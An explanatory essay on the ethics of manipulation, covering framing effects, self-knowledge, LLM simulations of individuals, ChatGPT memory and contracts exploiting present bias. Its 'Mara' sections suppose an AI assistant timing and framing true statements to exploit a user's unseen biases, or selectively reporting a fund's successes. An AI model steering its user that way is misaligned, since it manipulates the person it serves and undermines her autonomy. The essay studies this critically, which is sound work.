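# Exploiting cognitive vulnerabilities when an AI knows its user better than the user does

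## What does it mean to exploit a person's cognitive vulnerabilities?

Manipulation is a way of influencing what another person chooses. Philosophers usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which gives the person reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable way to refuse. Philosophers agree much less about what manipulation itself is. One prominent answer, the vulnerability-exploitation account, is that manipulators steer a person by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides, such as a mental shortcut, a bad mood, or a habit the person has never noticed.

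Much of the recent work on this question concerns advertisers and online platforms, and AI assistants are a newer case. An assistant that handles a user's messages, calendar and money can build up a user model, meaning everything it has stored or can infer about her traits, moods, habits and likely responses. She is also its principal, the person whose wishes it is supposed to serve, and it regularly has to ask her what she wants. The same system may therefore hold a record of her weaknesses and choose how to word the questions it asks her.

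### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) explains the differences with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work longer hours. She can argue that late shifts will earn them more commission because shoppers stay out later in summer. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she acts openly and the staff can still decide that the extra money isn't worth it. If she instead threatens to fire them or holds a gun to their heads, she is coercing them, because she removes every acceptable option except the one she wants.

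Coercion takes away a person's choice without impairing their capacity to choose. A worker with a gun to his head has to understand his situation to give in to it, and he can easily explain afterwards why he did. Some people even refuse. Susser and colleagues mention Germans who, under threat of death, would not give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis.

A manipulator interferes with how someone makes a decision, so that she does what he wants without fully understanding why. Susser and colleagues distinguish this from coercion by how the person feels afterwards, which is "played" rather than "used". They argue that manipulation threatens self-government in a different way from coercion, but not that it is worse. Deception is one means of manipulation. If a manager threatens her staff with a convincing fake gun, they know that she is influencing them but are wrong about how. There are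 many other means, and Susser and colleagues hold that true statements can serve as well as false ones.

### Why the influence has to be hidden

Much of the argument relies on two stories about martinis. In one, you love martinis but ought not to drink, and your friends, who don't want to drink alone, keep putting the finest martinis in front of you until you give in. In the other, different friends know that you worry about your weight. They post articles online about the calories in alcohol, knowing you will probably see them, and you decide to stay sober that evening.

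According to Susser and colleagues, only the second group manipulated you. In the first story, you knew what your friends were doing, so you could weigh it, resent it and try to resist it. If you drank anyway, you acted on a bad reason, but it was your decision. In the second story, you thought you had made up your own mind, and you would feel differently about the decision if you learned why the articles had appeared.

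The second story makes benevolent steering harder to defend. The friends with the articles led you to a decision that you yourself consider better, and they still manipulated you. On this account, someone can manipulate you even into doing what you would have done anyway, because the harm lies in the interference with your autonomy, your capacity to act for reasons you recognise as your own. An AI assistant therefore could not clear itself of manipulation by pointing out that its user ended up richer or healthier. It could at most argue that the benefit outweighed the harm, which Susser and colleagues allow in extreme cases such as the rescue of a kidnapping victim.

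An influence is hidden, in the sense that matters for manipulation, if its target is unaware of it or if it defeats the assumptions she would normally use to work out what is going on. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has written at length on the ethics of influence, thinks hiddenness is too hard to define. If governments put graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, must they also disclose the psychological mechanism that makes the pictures effective? Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on assumptions that are usually right, and the average smoker can guess why the picture is there and roughly how it works. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings in the hope of driving smokers to drink, smokers would have had no chance of guessing right, and the influence would be hidden. The hiding must also be intended, because accidents and natural causes shape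 everyone's choices without anyone being a manipulator.

Not everybody accepts that manipulation must be hidden. Rival theorists define it as trickery, as pressure, or as interference with a person's response to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes the hiddenness account as especially influential, but objects that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, and it is hard not to notice someone nagging you. Susser and colleagues would treat the open guilt trip like the paraded martinis. They would say that it was coercion if you could not resist it, and that otherwise a bad reason moved you. This reply is consistent, but it implies that many competent speakers misuse the word, and a teenager who wears down his parents over a new phone does not seem to coerce them as a gunman would.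 The objection seems to me strong against hiddenness as a definition of all manipulation. It matters less for an assistant with a detailed model of its user, who may have no idea which of her habits lies behind the wording or timing of a question.

### The three marks of a manipulative practice

It is often impossible to establish that a particular person was manipulated, because that takes evidence about the influencer's intentions and about what went on in the target's head. Susser and colleagues therefore focus on manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They compare this distinction to the one between lying and deceiving. You can tell that someone lied by looking at the liar alone, but he has deceived only if somebody believed him. Manipulative practices are hidden, they exploit cognitive, emotional or other decision-making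 vulnerabilities, and they are targeted, meaning fitted to the known features of one person or group.

Of these marks of manipulation, only hiddenness is strictly necessary. Exploiting a vulnerability is how a manipulator makes a hidden influence work. Targeting makes manipulation worse, because a strategy fitted closely to one person's weaknesses is more likely to succeed, but a hidden influence aimed at nobody in particular is still manipulative.

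A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), is less clear on this point. It defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities", which seems to make covertness, targeting and exploitation all part of the definition. The longer article is more careful, and the difference affects how particular cases are judged. For example, the ride-hailing company Uber sent drivers who tried to log off messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" These messages play on a well-documented fixation with goals, even meaningless ones, but Susser and colleagues judge them not manipulative because the pressure is in plain view and hardly targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to the days when a driver's bills fell due, because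 the driver could no longer tell how the company was using the same weakness.

### Vulnerabilities, biases and blind spots

A cognitive vulnerability is a feature of how a person thinks or feels that lets others steer their choices without giving reasons. Nearly everyone shares many of these vulnerabilities, including cognitive biases, the systematic errors that come from relying on mental shortcuts. For example, an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it (anchoring), and people give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind (availability). People can also exploit emotions. Someone who knows that his partner still feels guilty about last week can mention it in passing during an unrelated argument to make her more likely to give in.

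Other vulnerabilities belong to particular people. Susser and colleagues distinguish structural vulnerabilities, which come from belonging to a disadvantaged group, from individual ones, which come from a person's own history, personality and habits. Traditional billboards and television advertisements could target only vulnerabilities that most viewers shared. Digital surveillance exposes individual vulnerabilities, and comparing one person with many others may reveal dispositions that she cannot see herself.

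A blind spot is a disposition that affects a person's choices without her knowing she has it. Not every vulnerability is a blind spot. A man who knows he can't resist a sale can leave his credit card at home, a precaution he would have no reason to take if he didn't know.

### Framing and the disease problem

Framing is the choice of wording, order, emphasis and timing when presenting information or asking a question. In the standard demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes.

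One group of 152 people read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option and 28 percent chose the gamble. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under Program C, while under Program D there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In the second group, 22 percent chose the certain option and 78 percent chose the gamble.

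The programmes are the same in both versions, because if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. The gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600, so on average it saves 200, as many as the certain option. Changing only the description reversed which option most people chose.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and that each further unit counts for less. The step from $10 to $20, for example, feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. Saving 600 lives therefore doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. With deaths, the same effect makes people prefer the gamble. Six hundred deaths don't feel 50% worse than 400, so people would rather risk 600 than accept 400 for certain. Their theory also holds that losses provoke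 a stronger response than equal gains, which is why many people turn down a fair bet on a coin toss.

The effect has been replicated. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier replication project with 6,344 participants, which found a gap of 0.62 standard deviations between the two groups, a substantial effect but weaker than the original. A more serious question is whether the two versions give the same information. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader might suppose that some of them survive too. Incomplete descriptions do seem to account for part of the effect. But FORRT's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2026 experiment by the psychologist Michael DeKay in which 477 of the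 1,697 participants chose between completely described options. The effect persisted among those 477.

That result matters for equivalent frames, which are accurate descriptions of the same facts that differ only in presentation. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate has also told her that it has a 10 percent fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that she is more likely to agree to the operation if she hears the survival rate.

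How a person frames a decision depends on the person as well as the wording. Tversky and Kahneman define a decision frame as the decision-maker's own conception of her options and their outcomes, and say it depends partly on her norms, habits and personal characteristics. The same sentence can therefore strike two people differently, and a user model might record how it strikes one of them.

### Moods, and the Facebook memo

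Some vulnerabilities come and go within a day. In the spring of 2020, Rachev and colleagues gave the disease problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries, and those who reported more stress and more worry about the coronavirus showed a larger framing effect. This finding is a correlation from a survey that recruited through social media, and earlier experiments on emotion and framing had mixed results. Still, it is some evidence that a passing mood can make a lasting bias worse.

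The best-known allegation that a company planned to profit from such moods dates from May 2017, when *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document. Dixit summarised it for BuzzFeed News in *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*. According to the document, Facebook's algorithms could detect from posts and contacts when users as young as 14 felt "anxious", "useless" or a "failure", and advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". It also described a weekly pattern in which teenagers built confidence from Monday to Thursday and broadcast their achievements at the weekend.

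Facebook called the story's premise misleading in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* and stated that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis on anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used it to target advertisements. Facebook conceded that the research had bypassed its normal review process.

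The dispute revived when Grassley (2025), chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Facebook's parent company, Meta, about claims by the whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams that advertisers had targeted teenage girls with beauty products and weight-loss supplements after they took down a selfie. He wrote that the company's 2017 denial "appears misleading". His evidence included internal messages in which a senior executive asked whether Facebook was unable to confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or feelings, and the deputy chief privacy officer answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." The messages are good evidence that people inside the company doubted the denial, but they don't prove that any advertiser reached a particular girl at a particular low moment.

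Susser and colleagues, writing before these messages came out, left open whether Facebook had done this, but they had no doubt about how to classify the practice if it had. It would single out individuals, exploit their insecurity by design, and remain hidden, since few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment.

### Mara's savings

Cases involving an AI assistant can be much less lurid. In one hypothetical case, an assistant must ask its user, Mara, whether to move 20,000 euros of her savings into an investment fund. The assistant has learned that she agrees to almost anything after 10 p.m. and that she gives losses too much weight. She believes neither of these things about herself, so both are blind spots.

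The assistant can truthfully tell Mara that the fund beat a savings account in 8 of the last 10 five-year periods, or that it failed to in 2 of them. These are equivalent frames, since each statement follows from the other, but they are unlikely to have the same effect on her. The fund can fail to beat a savings account without losing any money. However, someone who hears the second statement may well take the savings account as her reference point and count every shortfall as a loss, and Mara overrates losses.

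Her two weaknesses can also push her towards opposite answers. She is more likely to say yes to any question late at night, and more likely to say no if she is told about the 2 failures. An assistant that wanted her to put her money in the fund could ask at half past ten at night and mention the 8 successes, while one that wanted her to leave it alone could wait until morning and mention the failures. Neither would have told her anything false. Even an assistant with no preference has to choose when to ask and how to word the question, knowing roughly how those choices will affect her answer.

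Mara doesn't know what the assistant knows about her. If it knows her better than she knows herself, does that change what counts as exploitation? Can either sentence exploit her even though both are true?

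## Can an AI know a person's biases and moods better than the person does?

An assistant could know Mara better than she knows herself in four ways. It could describe her traits more accurately, such as how anxious or sociable she is. It could read her mood at a given moment more accurately. It could better predict what she will choose. It could also know better how her choice would change if it asked the same question in other words or at another hour.

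An AI has direct knowledge of a person's vulnerability only if it knows how her choice would change when presented differently. Suppose an assistant is 95 percent sure that one user will refuse to invest in a fund however it words the question. It can predict his answer very well, but that doesn't help it steer him. Another user says yes 40 percent of the time when she hears about the fund's failures and 70 percent when she hears about its successes. The assistant will often guess her answer wrong, but it can raise the chance of a yes by 30 percentage points by telling her about the successes instead of the failures.

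Traits and moods are at best clues to this kind of sensitivity. For example, stressed people showed a larger framing effect on average during the pandemic, but a particular stressed person may be hard to sway.

To show that an AI knows a person better than the person does, a researcher needs to score both the AI's judgement and the person's own against an independent record. Most studies of AI lack such a record because they treat the person's own answers as the truth.

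### Why people misjudge themselves

The psychologist Simine Vazire proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model in 2010 to predict where people misjudge themselves. It builds on an older grid, the Johari window. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* explains that the grid sorts aspects of personality by whether the person knows about them and whether others do. The "blind area" contains the aspects that others can see but the person can't.

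Vazire expected people to be the best judges of traits that are hard to observe from outside, such as anxiety, and poor judges of traits they badly want to have, such as intelligence. She had participants rated by themselves, their friends and strangers, then compared the ratings with how the participants performed and behaved in laboratory tests. Participants were the best judges of their own anxiety, but their friends were better judges of their intellect. *Believing in one's abilities* summarises later studies of abilities that found much the same. Peers and friends often judged people's verbal intelligence more accurately than the people themselves did, but people were better judges of how well they understood themselves and others.

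This evidence suggests that moods are among the hardest things for an outsider to know better than the person who has them. But an AI assistant can read all of a person's messages, which few friends do.

People also underrate their own biases. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked people how prone they were to various biases. Respondents rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading about the bias that might have inflated them.

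Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from seeing less bias in themselves than in others. Scientists surveyed for *Biases in ecological research* rated the risk of bias as much lower in their own studies than in other people's, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Judging oneself and others together may reduce the gap. In three large studies reported in *Bias in bias recognition*, Wang and Jeon (2020) found that people attributed more bias to others than to themselves, but the difference faded when participants made predictions about both at the same time. Similarly, in the three replications reported in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, people rated themselves as less predictable than others, but the effect was smaller than in the original experiment, and it was weak or absent when the same participants judged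 both themselves and others.

People can admit to being biased in general and still not know what influenced a particular choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of several pairs of stockings laid out on a table. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right and explained their choice by its quality. Nobody mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference. The shoppers were wrong about how presentation had affected their choice, which is what a manipulator would want to know.

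Their mistake was discovered because someone had recorded their choices. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) similarly compared people's beliefs about how they typically behave with audio recordings of their daily lives. Such a record could also show whether a machine knew those people better than they knew themselves.

### Judging personality from Facebook likes

Early work on machine judgement focused on traits. One study of over 58,000 Facebook users predicted their personalities from the pages they had liked. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, the predictions correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at between 0.29 and 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in people's scores.

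In the better-known study, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) found that a computer's judgements of users agreed with the users' own questionnaire scores more closely than their friends' judgements did. They used LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors that add little, and cross-validated it, as *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* describes, by testing the predictions on users whose data had not been used in the fitting.

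This is often taken to show that a computer can know you better than your friends do. It can't show that the computer knows you better than you do, because your own answers are the standard of accuracy. The study also looked at some outcomes outside the questionnaire, such as substance use, and the computer's judgements predicted some of these better than users' ratings of themselves did. That is modest evidence that the computer picked up something about people's traits that their own descriptions missed, but it doesn't show how those people would respond to a change of wording.

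### Simulated interviewees

Large language models can now simulate a person's answers to almost any question. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, on topics ranging from their childhood to their views on policing. They then put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told it to imitate that person.

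The participants and their simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The simulations picked the participant's own answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their original answers only 81 percent of the time. The headline result divides 69 by 81 to conclude that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers.

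A score of 100 percent would have meant that the simulation predicted a person's answers as well as her own answers did two weeks apart. The simulation scored 85 percent, so the participants' own answers were still the better guide. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that the score covers questionnaires and set tasks, and doesn't show that a simulation could pass for the person in conversation or keep up with her over time.

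Park and colleagues revised the study in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave some simulations participants' survey answers as well as their interviews. These simulations reproduced personality scores well. Their scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' own, compared with 0.95 when participants retook the test themselves. However, much of this knowledge came from what participants had said. In the interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can usefully infer that she probably has no supervisor at work, but she already knows whether she has one.

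Choices with money at stake were harder to predict. Participants played five economic games, including one in which a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices differed by 0.21 on average from their own choices two weeks later. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and the simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29. Adding the interviews and surveys didn't help. Compared with real people, the simulations kept making choices closer to those of a player who cares only about earnings.

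Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves but not how that understanding translates into behaviour. If so, a model built from what a person says about herself will tend to have the same blind spots she does.

### Digital twins and the average person

A simulation of a particular person is often called a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that any such twin is incomplete, because no set of inputs fully captures someone. It is harder to establish whether a twin captures anything about the person that isn't true of most people like them.

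In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each digital twin had one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, including 48 from classic experiments on mental shortcuts and biases. The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. For example, if the person chose 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833.

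The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. The same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, a score not significantly different from the full twins'. Knowing hundreds of a person's answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. It helped more with ranking people on a given question, but the average correlation between twins and humans was still only 0.20, against 0.15 with demographic facts alone.

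Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they compared each person's answers with her simulation's across many questions. If nearly everybody supports clean water and hardly anybody supports higher parking charges, a model that predicts those majority views for everyone will match each person's pattern of answers fairly well. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and tested whether the twins could tell people apart.

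The 2026 revision of Park's study tested this directly. Simulations based only on demographic facts matched a generic simulation, not based on anyone in particular, 75 percent of the time and the actual person only 61 percent of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the generic one 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent of the time. Participants matched their own earlier answers 80 percent of the time. So the best recent simulations do capture something individual, at least about survey attitudes. This may have been an easier test than Peng's, since a life-story interview covers many of the same themes as the General Social Survey.

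A model can have low error without distinguishing one person from another. One model in the revised study had the smallest error on the economic games, 0.24, by giving almost everyone the same answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality. Most of the models it tested gave answers close to those of people in general, and only GPT-4 showed clear, though limited, signs of describing the individual.

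### Predicting the effect of a different wording

None of this shows whether an AI can predict how a person's answer would change under another framing. Suppose one wording gets 55 percent of people to agree to something and another gets 65 percent. A model that predicts 60 percent both times is off by only 5 points each time, but it misses the whole effect of the wording. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point, and it scores the ability to predict answers separately from the ability to predict how they change.

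Language models can partly predict which messages move people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) simulated 400 respondents for each of four news-style messages about crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus, and compared the results with an experiment on real people. The simulations largely got the pattern right but greatly exaggerated the effects. The messages moved real people's opinions on the topic in question by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. When the language model Qwen simulated respondents from demographic details, their opinions moved by 0.64, and a more elaborate method reduced this only to between 0.39 and 0.48. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, even the best-informed simulations overestimated experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9.

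These are also effects on groups, and someone trying to manipulate one person needs to know how that person would respond. In the disease problem, 72 percent of the group given one wording chose the certain option, compared with 22 percent of the group given the other. If the groups were otherwise alike, between 50 and 72 percent of people would switch from the certain option to the gamble when the wording changed. The experiment can't show who would switch, because nobody saw both versions.

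Researchers can estimate an intervention's effect on one person from how similar people responded. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) applies this method to messages that encouraged people to conserve resources. Statistical models used each participant's characteristics to predict how much she would consume with and without a message, and the difference was the estimated effect on her. But each participant experienced only one of the two conditions, so nobody could check the estimate for her.

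An assistant could do better because it asks the same person many questions. Suppose it made 100 small requests of Mara at random times, and she agreed to 45 of the 50 that came after 10 p.m. but only 30 of the 50 that came in the morning. That would be fairly good evidence that she is more agreeable at night. If the timing weren't random, the late requests might just have been easier to agree to. None of the studies above ran a test like this on individuals.

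### What ChatGPT stores about its users

Commercial assistants do keep records of individuals. The most detailed study of these records so far is *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their chat histories under EU data protection law and then donated them. The researchers searched the logs of 80 people for every point at which ChatGPT had updated its memory, and traced each update to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

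Only 84 entries, or 4 percent, followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or change something, using words such as "remember" or "store". ChatGPT created the other 96 percent on its own. Searching for set phrases may have missed a few unusual requests, but that seems unlikely to change the overall result.

About 52 percent of the entries contained psychological information. One recorded a user's fear of failure, especially in major career decisions. Another recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to doctors. Most were less revealing, since 73 percent of the psychological entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14 percent recorded emotions, which is about 7 percent of all entries. A stored note that someone has been lonely also doesn't show her mood today, and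 Dash and colleagues observe that ChatGPT favoured lasting facts over passing states. None of their categories covers how a person responds to wording or timing.

They also checked whether the entries were faithful to the conversations. Their headline figure, that 84 percent were directly grounded in what users had written, comes from a loose test that counts how many of an entry's words appeared somewhere in the user's history. They also had GPT-4o rate each entry against the user's full history. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Some of the apparently unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given. But the full history included ChatGPT's earlier memories, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one. When GPT-4o was given only the message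 that had triggered the entry, the average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.4 out of 5.

A stored memory can also match the conversation and still be wrong about the user. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana. The researchers compared the entries with the chats but didn't ask users whether the entries were right.

OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT's memory works. Its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that replaces the list of separate notes with an up-to-date picture of the user, drawn from many past conversations. The user can read and correct a summary of this picture. But according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary can leave things out, and the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Depending on the user's plan and settings, memory can also draw on connected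 apps such as Gmail. The list that Dash and colleagues counted is therefore only part of what ChatGPT can now use.

### Stale facts and false inferences

OpenAI acknowledged that the old memories went stale. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that accuracy over time in OpenAI's internal tests rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent with the new system. The new system therefore still failed about a quarter of the tests in which the passage of time mattered.

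A chatbot's information about a user can be out of date. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that she is training for a marathon and then tears a ligament. If she never mentions the injury, the chatbot may keep planning meals for an athlete. A chatbot may also mistake facts about someone else for facts about the user. A parent who asks about ADHD symptoms on behalf of a child may later get productivity advice for a person with attention difficulties.

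Users also reject inferences drawn from true facts. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would stop including his wife in travel plans. It later blamed the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about a bad day at work. He may have been right that the divorce had nothing to do with it. But because of the bias blind spot, a user's denial isn't conclusive, so it can be hard to tell whether an inference is false or just unwelcome.

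An assistant with a wrong model of its user can do harm even when it is trying to help. Suppose Mara spends a month asking about the risks of her mother's investments, and the assistant wrongly concludes that she gives losses too much weight. To correct for this, it tells her only about the 8 periods in which a fund did well. She becomes too optimistic about the fund because of an error in a record she may never have seen.

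Bad advice of this kind can be hard to notice. Someone who once mentioned being stressed about money might ask for career advice weeks later and hear mainly about better-paid jobs. Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the newspaper that memory definitely steers results but that nobody really knows by how much. The philosopher Lucy Osler worries that a chatbot that keeps describing a user as anxious can make that description feel more real to the user. The description might then become accurate because the chatbot repeated it, even if the chatbot never knew the user better than the user did.

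### How far the claim holds today

The claim that AI knows people better than they know themselves has some support for traits, since Facebook likes predicted a few outcomes better than users' self-ratings did. Newer simulations come close to matching people's descriptions of themselves, which is impressive but different from knowing them better than they know themselves. There is very little evidence about moods, where people start with an advantage. People's own earlier answers still predict their choices better than the best simulations do, and in games with real money those simulations did no better than predicting the average.

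People know little about their own sensitivity to framing. Mara's assistant can guess that the wording of a question could affect her answer just by assuming that she is like most people. If Mara believes that wording has no effect on her, the assistant is probably already closer to the truth than she is. So it is plausible that an AI today could understand common weaknesses better than the people who deny having them. But nobody has yet shown that an AI can reliably find a weakness peculiar to one person, such as Mara's habit of agreeing to things late at night.

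The disappointing results with simulations are only weak evidence that an assistant couldn't know a person's biases and moods better than she does. Those simulations relied mostly on what people said in interviews and surveys, whereas an assistant that handles someone's messages, calendar and money can see what she actually does. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could have talked to an interviewer for two hours without mentioning that they favored items on the right-hand side of the table, but a count of their choices revealed it.

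## How does knowing someone's unseen bias give control over a choice?

An influencer who knows about a person's bias still needs a way to use it. Economists have worked out how to do this by studying the contracts firms offer to people who misjudge their own self-control. Their examples involve gyms and casinos rather than AI, but they show what a firm gains from knowing something about a customer that she doesn't know herself.

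### Present bias and β

A person has present bias if she gives extra weight to whatever happens now, compared with everything that happens later. Economists call the weight she gives to later things β (beta). When she decides, she counts immediate costs and benefits in full and multiplies all the later ones by β:

value of an option = immediate payoff + β × (sum of all later payoffs)

If β is 1, she has no present bias. If β is 0.5, anything in the future counts half as much as it would today. (The full model also includes an ordinary discount for delay, which the examples below leave out.)

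Present bias makes people change their minds. Suppose a task will take an effort of 10 next Tuesday and bring a benefit of 16 the week after. Today both are in the future, so the person discounts them by the same factor, β, and the task looks worthwhile. On Tuesday the effort is immediate and the person discounts only the benefit, so the task may no longer look worthwhile.

A second number, β̂ (beta-hat), is what the person believes her β will be when the time comes to choose. She is sophisticated if β̂ equals β, fully naive if β̂ is 1 although β is lower, and partially naive if β̂ lies between β and 1. The gap between β̂ and β measures how much of her bias, given by β, she fails to anticipate.

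### A gym membership

In a hypothetical example, a gym customer loses 10 units of utility to effort during each visit and gains 16 later from better health. Her β is 0.5, but she believes it is 1. The gym offers her ten visits for a single fee, due later whether or not she turns up.

When she signs up, the effort, the benefit and the fee are all in the future. She expects to gain 16 − 10 = 6 from each visit, so she will accept a fee of up to 60 for ten visits. On the day of the first visit, she weighs 0.5 × 16 = 8 against an effort of 10 and stays home. She does the same nine more times and loses the 60, although everything the gym told her about prices, effort and health was true.

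If she had known her β, she would have foreseen that she would never go and paid nothing. Her bias would still have kept her from exercising, but the gym couldn't have made any money from it.

Now suppose that she is still naive but the gym doesn't know her β either. It may still sell her the membership, but it can't tell her apart from the customers who will turn up. It also has no particular reason to charge a flat fee, because if it takes her at her own estimate, it expects to earn 60 either from a flat fee or by charging her 6 at each visit. A gym that knows her β knows that charging by the visit would earn nothing, because she won't come, while the flat fee would earn 60. The knowledge is therefore worth 60 to the gym, but only as long as she doesn't have it too.

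DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-Control*, studied which contracts earn a firm the most from customers who have this bias and are partly unaware of it. They distinguished investment goods, such as gym visits, where the effort comes before the benefit, from leisure goods, such as credit card spending, where the pleasure comes first. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) summarises the result for contracts with a fixed fee and a price per use, reporting that the most profitable price per use is below the firm's cost per use for investment goods and above it for leisure goods.

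The same contract can help one customer and exploit another. Suppose a second customer has a β of 0.7 and knows it. If entry is free, she values a visit at 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, which is more than the effort of 10, so she goes. A charge of 2 at the door would bring the total to 12, and she would stay at home. She is therefore glad to pay 20 in advance for ten free visits, which leaves her 40 better off. The first customer would also agree to pay 20, but she would never go. Eliaz and Spiegler describe this kind of pricing as a commitment device for sophisticated customers, who know their bias, and an exploitation device for naive ones.

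### How a casino finds its naive customers

So far the gym has needed to know each customer's β. Eliaz and Spiegler asked what a firm could do if it knew only that some of its customers misjudge themselves. Their model doesn't assume any particular bias. Customers' tastes change after they sign a contract, and customers differ in how likely they think this change is.

Their example is a casino visitor who wants to play a slot machine once and would pay at most $6 to do so. Once he has tried it, he will pay up to $5 for each of ten more games. The casino lets him choose between paying $6 a game and taking a promotion with a free first game and ten more for $49.99.

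A naive visitor expects to play once under either offer, so he takes the promotion to get a free game. After that game, ten more are worth $50 to him, so he pays $49.99 for them. A sophisticated visitor predicts this and chooses to pay $6 a game instead. After the first game, he values another at only $5, so he stops rather than pay $6.

Visitors sorted themselves by choosing an offer, so the casino never had to find out who was naive. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that in this simple case the casino earns the most it can from each visitor. So a detailed file on every visitor would not have raised its profits. When customers vary across more degrees of naivety, the firm earns more from the more naive ones and can still serve everyone.

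They call the single free game the naive visitor's "imaginary" action and the eleven games his "real" one. He accepts the contract because he expects to take the imaginary action, and the casino profits from the real one. They call a contract exploitative if it takes more from a customer than he was willing to pay when he signed it. *Behavioral Contract Theory*, a review of the field, instead describes exploitative contracts as ones designed primarily to take advantage of people's mistakes. The two definitions can give different results. For example, a gym that sold flat memberships because it honestly believed everyone would come could take more from a customer than her visits were worth, without having designed the contract to do so.

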